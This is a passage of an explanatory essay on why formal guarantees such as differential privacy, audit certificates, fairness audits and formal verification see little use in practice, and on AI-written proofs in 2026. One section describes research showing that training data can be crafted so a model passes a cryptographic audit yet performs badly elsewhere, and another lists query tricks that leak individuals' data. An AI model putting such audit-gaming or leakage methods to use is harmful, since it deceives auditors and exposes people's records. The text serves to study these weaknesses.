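|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A small amount of noise disappears when the program adds it to a very large number. |
| Running time | An analyst writes a query that runs slowly only if a certain person is in the data. |
| Database errors | An analyst writes a query that divides by zero only if a certain person is in the data. |
| Open-ended queries | The privacy budget runs out, or a malicious analyst finds a bug in a complicated system. |
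| Trust | The organization that holds the true data misuses it or passes it on. |
| Security and access | A thief or a careless employee releases the original records. |
| Data collection | The organization collects more than it needs because it considers the data safe. |

Running time and database errors are much less of a problem when outsiders can't write their own queries. A statistics office that publishes one fixed set of tables avoids most of the risk faced by a company that lets customers query its data. The last three hazards would remain even if the code had no mistakes.

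### Certificates for secret models

A proof about a model's behavior can also fail because of the data it uses. Suppose an insurer wants to convince an auditor that its model for judging claims is accurate. A zero-knowledge proof, a tool from cryptography, lets the insurer prove that the model passes a check without revealing the model. Another tool, called a commitment, prevents the insurer from switching to a different model after the audit.

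These proofs typically certify how the model performs on one fixed set of audit records. That performance is good evidence about future customers only if the insurer settled on its model without knowing those records. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who knows the audit records can prepare training data that makes a model accurate on them and wrong almost everywhere else. In one test, the model scored over 99 percent in the audit and under 30 percent on new records from the same source. Other models looked almost perfectly fair in the audit but were extremely unfair on new data. Common statistical checks on the training data did not detect the manipulation.

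The cryptography worked correctly, and Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier schemes are not technically broken. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them if the auditor uses a public dataset. The attack requires a dishonest company, and most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, although early tests on neural networks suggested similar results.

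The fix is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh records. With 10,000 records, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model passes with a true error rate more than 4 percentage points above the target. With 40,000 records, the margin falls to 2 points. The auditor can't safely reuse records that the company has seen, so each new audit needs more labeled data.

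No such repair is ready for privacy certificates. One scheme lets a company prove that it ran DP-SGD correctly on its training data. But the company chooses the data and can include many copies of one person's record, which weakens that person's protection as repeated passages do in VaultGemma. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could digitally sign their own records, which would make duplicates obvious, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

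### What a buyer would have to check

A vendor may offer a hospital software for publishing patient statistics, with a proof that it satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1. Before relying on the proof, the hospital needs to know how the program generates noise, how it handles missing values, whether one patient can have several records, and who can send queries or measure how long they take. Few hospitals employ people who know enough about privacy theory, computer arithmetic and databases to answer these questions. Even specialists have published fixes for such software that other specialists soon broke.

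If the vendor keeps its code secret, the hospital can't check most of this. Desfontaines considers secret code strictly worse than a flawed open library, because outsiders can at least find the open library's flaws. Near and Darais argue for standards and certification, so that buyers could rely on a qualified inspector instead of studying the details themselves. They intended their guidelines as a first step toward such a standard.

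These faults probably explain little of the low use described so far, because most of the developers in the interviews and experiments never got far enough to worry about rounding. But the faults make careful deployment more expensive, and some existing deployments may protect people less than their published ε implies.

### Whether the faults count against guarantees

Defenders of formal guarantees can reply that engineers know how to fix most of these problems. Near and Darais wrote in 2023 that most libraries designed for practical use already dealt with rounding. Programmers can also run the tool from Cebere and colleagues alongside their ordinary tests with little extra work. Proofs about the actual code are becoming possible too. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) presents a program that follows every rounding step. It found the fault in the standard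 noise method in as little as six seconds, and it proved that an implementation of Mironov's snapping mechanism is private. Both results are for a 16-bit format, where the noise generator has only 2,048 starting values. Double precision has over 4 trillion times as many, so for now this kind of proof doesn't cover the software people use.

Methods without guarantees run on the same computers and also have bugs. An unverified network, too, gives different answers when the order of addition changes. An organization that protects people by deleting their names can also make programming mistakes, and its method may reveal a new employee's salary even when the code has no bugs. A formal definition makes mistakes easier to find. Cebere and colleagues could recognize a leak because differential privacy defines exactly what one record may change. A tester has nothing so definite to check in a promise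 to "anonymize" data.

This reply is a convincing reason to prefer a guarantee to nothing, but repaired faults can return. In one library that Cebere and colleagues tested, the original research code had used the right limit on one person's influence, and developers apparently introduced the error when they moved the code to a new package. A guarantee may also lead an organization to publish data it would otherwise have withheld, and a hidden fault then does more harm than having no guarantee would have done.

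Ordinary tests can run on the deployed system, so they include the rounding that a proof about exact arithmetic leaves out. The digit reader that passed verification and then got 0.11 percent of its answers right would have failed such a test immediately. But a test that used ten images at a time would have missed the version that fails only when it reads images one at a time.

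## Who pays for a guarantee and who benefits

A hospital that buys faulty privacy software may never notice the fault, and if records leak, its patients suffer most. With the other methods too, an organization that adopts a guarantee immediately accepts lower accuracy or uses more computing power or staff time, while much of the benefit goes to patients, borrowers or job applicants. The benefit is often that a harm never happens, and a manager can't easily put a value on that.

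### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a lender's model makes a million decisions a year, and each mistake costs the lender $20. A method with a formal guarantee would lower the model's accuracy by one percentage point, adding 10,000 mistakes and costing the lender $200,000 a year. In return, the lender would be less likely to face a legal claim for $5 million. Because $200,000 is 4 percent of $5 million, the method pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a claim by at least 4 percentage points.

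If the chance was initially 3 percent, even a method that removed the risk entirely would lose money. If it was 10 percent, the method would have to cut it to 6 percent or less to break even. The lender can measure the lost accuracy fairly quickly by running both models on old applications. But a lender that has never faced such a claim can hardly tell whether its risk is 3 percent or 10 percent, so it has to guess whether the method would save more than it costs.

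The lender also has no financial reason to count harm that it won't have to pay for. If a failure would do $20 million of damage, the lender might pay only $5 million of that in claims. A method that costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of failure by 2 percentage points would prevent $400,000 of expected damage, so society would gain. But the lender would turn it down, because its own expected claims would fall by only $100,000.

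By this arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in risk ought to justify using conformal prediction, which doesn't lower accuracy. Yet few uses of it are documented, which suggests that many companies expect almost no benefit for themselves, or that calibration data and staff time cost more than outsiders assume.

### Why buyers rarely reward a strong guarantee

Customers could give vendors a reason to offer stronger protection by paying more for it, but they would have to recognize it first. For example, two vendors might sell "differentially private" statistics software, one with ε set to 1 and the other with ε set to 10. In a trial, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of 1.4 with the first product and 0.14 with the second. The buyer can see that the second is ten times as precise, but not that it gives weaker privacy protection. The first vendor loses the sale and has a good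 reason to raise its ε.

When buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good products can't charge extra for it and may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. The problem is worst for privacy guarantees, because a leak may stay hidden for years. It is milder for conformal prediction, because a buyer who learns the true answers can count how often the prediction sets contained them.

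### What the law requires

A law can make up for weak customer demand. It could require a guarantee, a measurement or only a document, and these differ greatly in how much they help the people affected. None of the rules in the table requires a guarantee.

| Rule | What an organization must do | Type of requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Have an outsider compare how hiring software treats each sex and race, and post a summary | Measurement | In force since July 2023 |
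| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Give notice of AI use in employment decisions, and not use AI to discriminate | Document, plus liability for the outcome | In force since January 2026 |
| US order on disparate-impact liability | Nothing, because the order is addressed to federal agencies | None | Signed in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy, and look for bias | Measurement and documents | Starts in December 2027 or later |
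| EU privacy law on anonymous data | Assess whether anybody could realistically identify the people in the data | Risk assessment | In force, with new draft guidelines |

### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Each year an independent auditor must calculate every group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of a discriminatory effect. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law, though it may be breaking others.

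Even as a measurement, the audit can miss disparities. If the software gives applicants a score, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. Those shares could be equal even if an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent calls in very different shares of each group. Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and 15 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues analyzed 116 audits and found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

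Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and the required notice to applicants from 13. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies.

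The missing audits don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, so two companies can use the same program and only one has to audit it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up question from the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

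The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the auditing business said in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 gives every rejected applicant's lawyer evidence. In the earlier invented example of a $5 million claim, an employer certain to pay the full fine would still save money by hiding the result if publishing it raised the chance of a claim by more than 11 percentage points.

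The fine was also far from certain. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

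### Liability for the outcome

The New York law relied partly on the fear of federal enforcement to make employers act on a bad audit. That fear weakened after April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally. The order did not repeal the underlying statutes, and workers can still sue, but it lowers the expected cost of running a biased model and therefore the reward for finding and correcting the bias.

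Illinois, by contrast, has amended its Human Rights Act to require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and to ban its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers there are liable for what the software does, not just required to post a number. This gives them a reason to reduce a gap as well as measure it, although they can do so by any means, including dropping the software.

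### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act goes further than either, at least on paper. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to mislead a model. A neural network verifier is one way to show robustness, but the article doesn't require a proof. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that developers will normally comply through ordinary testing.

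Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

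A type of system that reaches the market before the deadline for the new duties can stay on sale without meeting them, provided its design doesn't change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, which could discourage them from adding a safeguard later.

The same regulation eases one obstacle to fairness work, the lack of data on race and other sensitive traits. A new article lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterward. Under the regulation, companies have no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group, which allows a fairly clean test. If lack of data is holding developers back, European companies should start correcting bias in these lower-risk systems voluntarily, whereas little will change if the problem is incentives.

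### Whether differential privacy counts as anonymization

Companies could gain much more from a formal guarantee under privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers data about identifiable people but not anonymous data. If regulators treated differential privacy as proof of anonymity, a company could free a dataset from the GDPR's restrictions by adding noise.

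The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance in July 2026 to update an opinion from 2014. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safe to treat as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it with other data or infer facts about the person. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the guidelines don't tell readers when to use differential privacy or any other technique. Comments were open until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

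Differential privacy limits what anyone could learn, whatever they already know, but the legal test considers only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. If no practical attack exists, a release with an ε of 10 might pass the test, and so might a table of broad categories with no formal guarantee.

Data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. If the institute itself has no realistic way to identify the patients, it may be able to treat the exact records as anonymous. A hospital and an institute that can get this result with access controls and a contract have little legal reason to accept noise as well.

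Under the draft, a proof with a small ε would be useful evidence in an assessment but would have no special status, and a company can't know in advance how much weight a regulator will give it.

### Do mandates produce minimal compliance?

Critics of mandates argue that a company forced to adopt a safeguard will choose the cheapest version that satisfies the rule. As they would predict, the New York law created business for auditors, whom employers pay, but no comparable demand for methods that reduce bias. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

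But the law was unusually easy to sidestep. It set no pass mark, let employers decide for themselves whether it covered their software, and was enforced only in response to complaints. A stricter law might do better. Some employers may also do more than the law requires, out of caution or concern for their reputation. One, for example, posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its software.

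A mandate for a formal guarantee would need much more detail than any of these laws contain. For differential privacy, lawmakers would have to set a maximum ε, the privacy unit and the period over which privacy losses add up. A census would probably need different values than a keyboard app. For fairness, lawmakers would have to choose among conflicting metrics.

None of these rules includes such a mandate, so the clearest test of the incentives explanation has not happened yet. The closest case is the US census, where the law required confidentiality but let the Census Bureau choose the method.

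### What Canadian companies say

Companies' accounts suggest that privacy laws change what they do, but seldom move them toward formal guarantees. In *Adopt a PET!*, Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2026) asked 22 people who work in Canadian industry six open questions between May 2024 and January 2025. PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, which include differential privacy and methods for computing on encrypted data.

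Seven participants said that regulation can encourage companies to adopt such technologies. But when the researchers asked for an example of a widely adopted one, participants named encryption, access controls, password managers and the removal of identifying details. One named DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. Nobody mentioned differential privacy. This is limited evidence that they were unfamiliar with it, because they were asked what was common in their industry, and someone who knew differential privacy well might still have answered "encryption".

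Regulation had also led one participant's company to a cheaper solution: collecting less sensitive data. This can protect people better than adding noise, since data that a company doesn't have can't be leaked. Low use of differential privacy therefore doesn't always mean that people are poorly protected.

Participants mostly named practical barriers. A tool has to fit existing systems, give accurate results, work at a larger scale, be affordable and have the support of staff and managers. Finding out whether two tools work together also takes a lot of time. Some participants were unsure whether the law covered their data, and one said their company's lack of an official compliance process was a known gap.

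Several barriers had more to do with other companies than with the technology. Participants looked to competitors, clients and large firms to see what was normal. One said that a small company has to explain to its customers why it uses technology that big corporations haven't fully adopted. The same pressure can favor a method once it becomes standard, and another participant called such measures "a key selling point for our clients". A guarantee that few companies use therefore has little commercial value, which helps keep it rare.

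Many of the companies relied on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services to keep them compliant, or paid a consultant to follow the rules for them. One participant had hired a consultant out of fear of a fine. Shafieinejad and colleagues object that customers usually can't see inside a vendor's product, so they can't check whether it protects data as promised. Outsourcing is probably still a reasonable choice for a small company, because it has even less chance of checking a proof. If most companies take whatever their cloud provider offers, a few large providers could do more to spread a guarantee than thousands of separate buyers.

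Shafieinejad and colleagues suspect that a key barrier is that decision-makers have never heard of the newer methods. Their survey can't distinguish people who don't know about these methods from people who considered and rejected them, because its questions didn't mention differential privacy by name. The sample is also small, with 22 participants, and 16 of them responded through a non-profit institute's contact list, so they may know more about privacy than most of Canadian industry. The researchers suggest that research institutes could issue certificates for privacy methods, preferably ones that match regulators' requirements.

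### The fate of specialist vendors

Two firms that sold formal privacy guarantees no longer operate independently, which may mean there is little demand from companies that can't build such guarantees themselves. Tumult Labs, which worked on the census and Wikipedia releases, wound down its business in March 2025, when its team joined LinkedIn. OpenDP, a Harvard-based project that develops free privacy software, took over its code. LeapYear, another specialist, became part of the cloud data company Snowflake in 2023.

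Two cases are too few to settle much, since startups close or sell themselves for many reasons, but these two are consistent with weak demand from ordinary companies. Tumult's best-known clients were a government agency and a charity, not typical software customers. Still, a large company doesn't hire a whole team of specialists in something it considers worthless, and LinkedIn already used differential privacy in its service for marketers. The guarantee seems to be worth most to organizations with enough data and money to employ their own experts, which leaves independent vendors with the customers who value it least.

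Snowflake may matter more than either startup did. Building a guarantee into a data service that companies already pay for avoids several of the barriers reported in the Canadian survey, including having to find compatible tools. Customers still have to choose a privacy budget and accept noisier answers.

### When a guarantee opens access to data

The incentive problem is much smaller when the organization that pays for a guarantee also benefits from it. According to Shafieinejad and colleagues, privacy experts usually promise that customers will trust the company more and that the company will be able to share sensitive data with partners or let others process it. The gain in trust is hard to verify because customers can't see the guarantee, but there are some real examples of the data-sharing benefit.

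Adding noise made it possible to publish a set of Wikipedia statistics. In the US energy industry, companies are wary of sharing electricity readings because they can show when people are at home, but OhmConnect released data from a sample of its customers with differential privacy. The corrected ε of 4.72 is not a strong guarantee, since in the worst case an observer could go from even odds to 99 percent certainty that a household's data were included. The release suggests that a formal method can persuade the people who approve data releases even when its guarantee is fairly weak.

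The lender loses accuracy compared with a model it already uses, but in these cases nothing would be released without the noise. Suppose a company holds data that would be worth $300,000 to outside researchers in exact form, but its lawyers will not allow an exact release. If noise lowers the value by a tenth, the company can earn $270,000 that it would not otherwise have had.

The same difference may explain why noise caused so much more anger in the census than on Wikipedia. Census users already had detailed local figures and saw them get worse, whereas nobody had been using the unpublished Wikipedia statistics. It also suggests that new deployments are most likely to come from datasets that lawyers have restricted and whose owners would gain by opening them. The nine large companies that Garrido and colleagues studied seem to have had such datasets.

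A company that profits from each data release has a reason to choose the largest ε, and so the weakest differential-privacy guarantee, that its lawyers will accept. The customers whose readings it publishes usually have no say in the choice.

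## How formal proof came into use for ordinary software and hardware

Some companies outside machine learning have paid for formal proof because their mistakes would have cost them more. Chip makers have used it since the 1990s and Amazon since about 2011, and most programmers rely on a weak form of it built into their programming languages. Full proofs of ordinary programs stayed rare until 2026, when AI models made them far cheaper. The need for a specification and the cost of failure changed much less, so this history helps distinguish between the possible reasons formal guarantees see little use in machine learning.

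### Chip design after the Pentium fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. Testing had missed the fault because, by Intel's estimate, it affected only about one in nine billion random divisions. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. After a public outcry it offered them to everyone and took a $475 million charge.

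The Pentium worked out each quotient in steps. At every step it looked up the next digit in a table, multiplied the divisor by that digit and subtracted the result from the remainder. Five entries in the table contained 0 instead of 2. When the chip used one of them it subtracted nothing, and the remainder was then too large for later steps to correct. A proof that the circuit works has to show that every entry keeps the remainder within a fixed limit, so it would have failed at those five.

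Division is also very easy to specify. By default, the IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, requires the result to be the exact quotient rounded to the nearest number the format can hold. This rule covers every pair of inputs. Double precision has about 2 × 10³¹ pairs even ignoring signs and exponents, which is too many to test.

Intel itself bore much of the cost when its chips were faulty, and it could afford specialists. Formal proof required nothing from the people who bought its chips. Intel's rival AMD commissioned a computer-checked proof of the division method in its K5 processor. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations.

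*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of chip-design software adopted formal methods early, while most of the software industry did not. When an engineer rearranges a circuit to make it smaller or faster, one common tool tries to prove that the new version always gives the same outputs as the old one. This takes almost no extra work from the engineer, because the old version serves as the specification.

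Proof tools were improving quickly around the time of the Pentium fault, so the case doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of incentives. But division had been just as easy to specify before 1994, and the sudden change was that chip makers learned how much a mistake could cost them.

### Amazon's cloud services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, keeps copies of its customers' data on many servers, any of which can fail at any moment. If two servers each carry out ten steps, those steps can occur in 184,756 orders. With three servers, there are about 5.6 trillion. If only a few of those orders cause data loss, ordinary testing will probably never run one of them.

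Starting in 2011, AWS engineers described some of their designs in TLA+, a mathematical language for systems that change step by step. A program then tried every order of events in a small version of each design. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that this testing found a sequence of at least 35 steps that could make the database DynamoDB lose data. The engineers learned TLA+ in two to three weeks. They had to write out the design themselves, but it was fairly easy to state the property they wanted, such as that the database never loses a change it has confirmed.

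This check covers a small version of the design but not the code, which may still contain programming mistakes. It is much weaker than a full proof, but AWS thought it was worth a few weeks' effort.

AWS customers benefit from some proofs without seeing them. A company that stores files there writes rules about who may read them, and several rules together can allow access that nobody intended. AWS translates the rules into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether they would permit any request from an outsider. The customer only has to ask whether the files are public. By 2022 AWS was running about a billion solver queries a day.

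AWS has also paid for full proof in one critical place, the program that decides whether to allow each request to its services. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues at AWS spent four years building a verified replacement, which they deployed in 2024. It handles about a billion requests a second and is three times as fast as the old version. One mistake there could expose a huge number of customers and drive them to a competitor, and AWS can spread the cost of four years' work over all of them. The company also employs Leo de Moura, the creator of the proof language Lean, as a vice president, according to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

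### Type checking

Type checking is the most widely used formal method, though few people think of it as proof. In many languages, a programmer declares, for example, that a function called "average" takes a list of numbers and returns a number. Before the program runs, a type checker confirms that no line of code gives the function a person's name instead. If the language's type system is sound, this guarantee holds for every run of the program on every input.

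The guarantee is weak, since a version of "average" that returned the largest number would pass. But it takes little effort to get. The specification is a word or two, which the checker can often infer, and the check finishes within seconds. The programmer who does this work also benefits from it, because an error missed now may take an afternoon to find later.

Some popular type checkers don't provide the theorem. The designers of TypeScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript with types, list a provably correct type system among their non-goals because they wanted a balance between correctness and productivity. Its many users seem content with a tool that catches most mistakes. The popularity of type checking is therefore better evidence that programmers like detecting errors with little effort than that they want guarantees.

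The Rust language requires more effort and gives a stronger guarantee. Its checker rules out common memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, but programmers have to organize their code so that the checker can determine which part owns which data. They can also switch off some of the checks, as Rust's own standard library does in places. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest that the foundation and AWS started in November 2024 to verify that library.

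### Why fuller proof stayed rare

The best-known full proof of a working program is for seL4, a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. The proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification says. It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of verified code per person per working day. The team spent around ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, according to Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026). In CompCert, a verified compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

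Newer tools find part of the proof automatically, but the user still has to help. Suppose a program searches a list for its largest number. The specification requires that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. The user may also have to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop, such as "the stored number is the largest so far". Dafny, one of these tools, needs such hints when it cannot complete a proof on its own, and its developers acknowledge that most programmers have never learned the logic needed to write them.

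For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who do this kind of work and analyzed 29 of the interviews. The table shows how many interviewees raised each of several main difficulties.

| Difficulty | Interviewees out of 29 |
|---|---|
| The work requires a lot of expertise. | 19 |
| Automated tools are too slow. | 16 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts. | 15 |
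| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes. | 12 |
| The cost may exceed the benefit. | 10 |
| Automated tools are black boxes. | 9 |

Maintenance matters so much because most software changes constantly. One interviewee complained that a slight change to a definition can break seemingly random proofs. Many interviewees therefore advised verifying only code that has stopped changing, though they also thought verification should start early in a project.

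Ten interviewees wanted more automation, but a tool that searches for a proof by itself may fail without showing why. The user then can't tell whether the program is wrong, the proof needs another hint or the search has gone in the wrong direction. Several people therefore did part of the proof by hand.

Of the 29 interviewees, 22 judged whether proof was worthwhile by how critical the software was. Eleven said proof works only when the requirements are well defined, and some found writing the specification harder than doing the proof. So even people with plenty of expertise faced other obstacles.

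Of the 30 people interviewed, 21 worked in universities or the public sector and 17 helped to develop the tools they used. They had good reason to speak well of the method, which makes their complaints about cost more convincing. But the study included hardly any ordinary developers, so it can't show how many of them would want a full proof if it were easy.

Chiari and colleagues give a more positive account. They interviewed seven practitioners at companies that use Dezyne, a tool for writing the control logic of machines. The companies include Philips, which makes medical equipment, and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Dezyne's language resembles an ordinary programming language. The tool checks the states that the logic can reach, then generates C or C++ code. In an example with a car's cruise control, it proves in a few seconds that the throttle is never active while the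 driver is pressing a pedal.

The practitioners reported that Dezyne improved correctness and hardly disrupted their work. They could handle large systems by splitting them up, though complex algorithms were still difficult. All seven worked for companies that had already adopted the tool, so their answers can't show how many companies tried it and gave up. One of the study's authors also works for the firm that sells it. Still, the answers suggest that engineers will accept a formal method when it proves a few clear properties and does some of their other work.

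### What AI changed in 2026

In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models make things up, but this does little harm when they write proofs, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects an invalid proof. The model then tries again. Nobody has to read the proof, provided it proves the right statement.

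The largest demonstration came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned 239 of them into specifications. Each specification requires the program to finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits).

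The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs ran to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One let certain inputs overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

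A comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because these proofs establish much less. A decompression library could pass even if it returned the wrong file every time, as long as it never crashed. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach, and they assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They don't cover libraries that the system loads separately or faulty hardware. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof to cover a complete run of a typical Linux program on x86. The companies used AI models with guidance from human experts.

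People had already done an important part of the work in Anthropic's project by writing the fuzz tests over many years. The team also didn't have to find out what each library was for, because "must not crash" is a requirement that suits nearly every program. A more ambitious proof showed that a decompression program in Linux follows its published standard, which people had also written long before.

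Other projects needed more human judgment. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (November 2026) proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read old messages. AI agents wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof on their own, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is 1/250 the length of the proof but three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

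Some programs have no specification to start from. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) reports on AI agents formalizing CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so the agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, tested each translation against real Python, and then proved statements about the translations. They have finished 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the program, and produced 418 bug reports. A faithful translation also reproduces the original's mistakes, and someone still has to decide which behavior is a mistake.

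Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but simple examples support their claim. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI model could prove this in a moment. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, divides the work accordingly. A team agrees on what the software should do, an AI agent writes the code, and a proof tool checks the code against what the team approved. Ordinary tests are used where proof isn't possible.

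In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) declares that AI has now made formal verification mainstream. Much of his evidence concerns new startups and well-known developers who are discussing it, which shows interest more than use. Still, difficulty was clearly a barrier, because once proofs became easier to produce, researchers quickly verified popular libraries whose specifications had been available for years. However, AI companies led several of the largest projects, and they had their own reasons to show what their models can do. It is not yet clear whether ordinary software companies will pay for such proofs and keep them up to date.

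### Which obstacles this removes for machine learning

Differential privacy probably has the most to gain. Its definition is already a precise specification, and many of its failures come from mistakes in ordinary code, such as the regression formula in diffprivlib that used the wrong limit. An AI model could try to prove that a library adds enough noise and totals its privacy losses correctly, and the proof would fail at a formula like that one. The model might also extend the proofs about rounding from a 16-bit format to double precision. A hospital could then run a proof checker instead of hiring several kinds of specialist, though it would still need someone to check whether the specification protects a patient or only a single record.

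If proofs were easier to produce, they could also help with the code that runs a neural network. A network's answers can change with the order in which the computer adds numbers, and a proof about the compiled program can take that order into account. But Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs, and large networks usually run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once.

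A greater problem is that many properties people want to prove about networks are false. When Claude found that a library could crash, it could often repair the code and prove the new version safe. A developer who learns that a slight change to a photo makes an image network misclassify it has no faulty line to correct, and retraining the network lowers its accuracy.

The noise in differential privacy won't disappear either. A better proof can reduce it where the current accounting overestimates the privacy loss, but mathematicians have known since 2009 that, for a simple count, essentially no method can do better than a whole-number version of the Laplace mechanism at the same ε. Even a proof that took no effort would not help a statistics office that finds the noise too damaging in figures for a village of 20 people.

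The main theorem of conformal prediction takes only a paragraph to prove, so the difficulty of proof was never what held back its use. Companies still need calibration data and a reason to care about average coverage. AI can't choose between conflicting fairness metrics by proving theorems about them. Proving that a neural network correctly detects pedestrians in camera images would require a formula for what counts as a pedestrian, which nobody can yet write.

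Nor would free proofs help the lender in the earlier example, whose entire cost came from less accurate decisions.

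## What this record implies for alignment techniques

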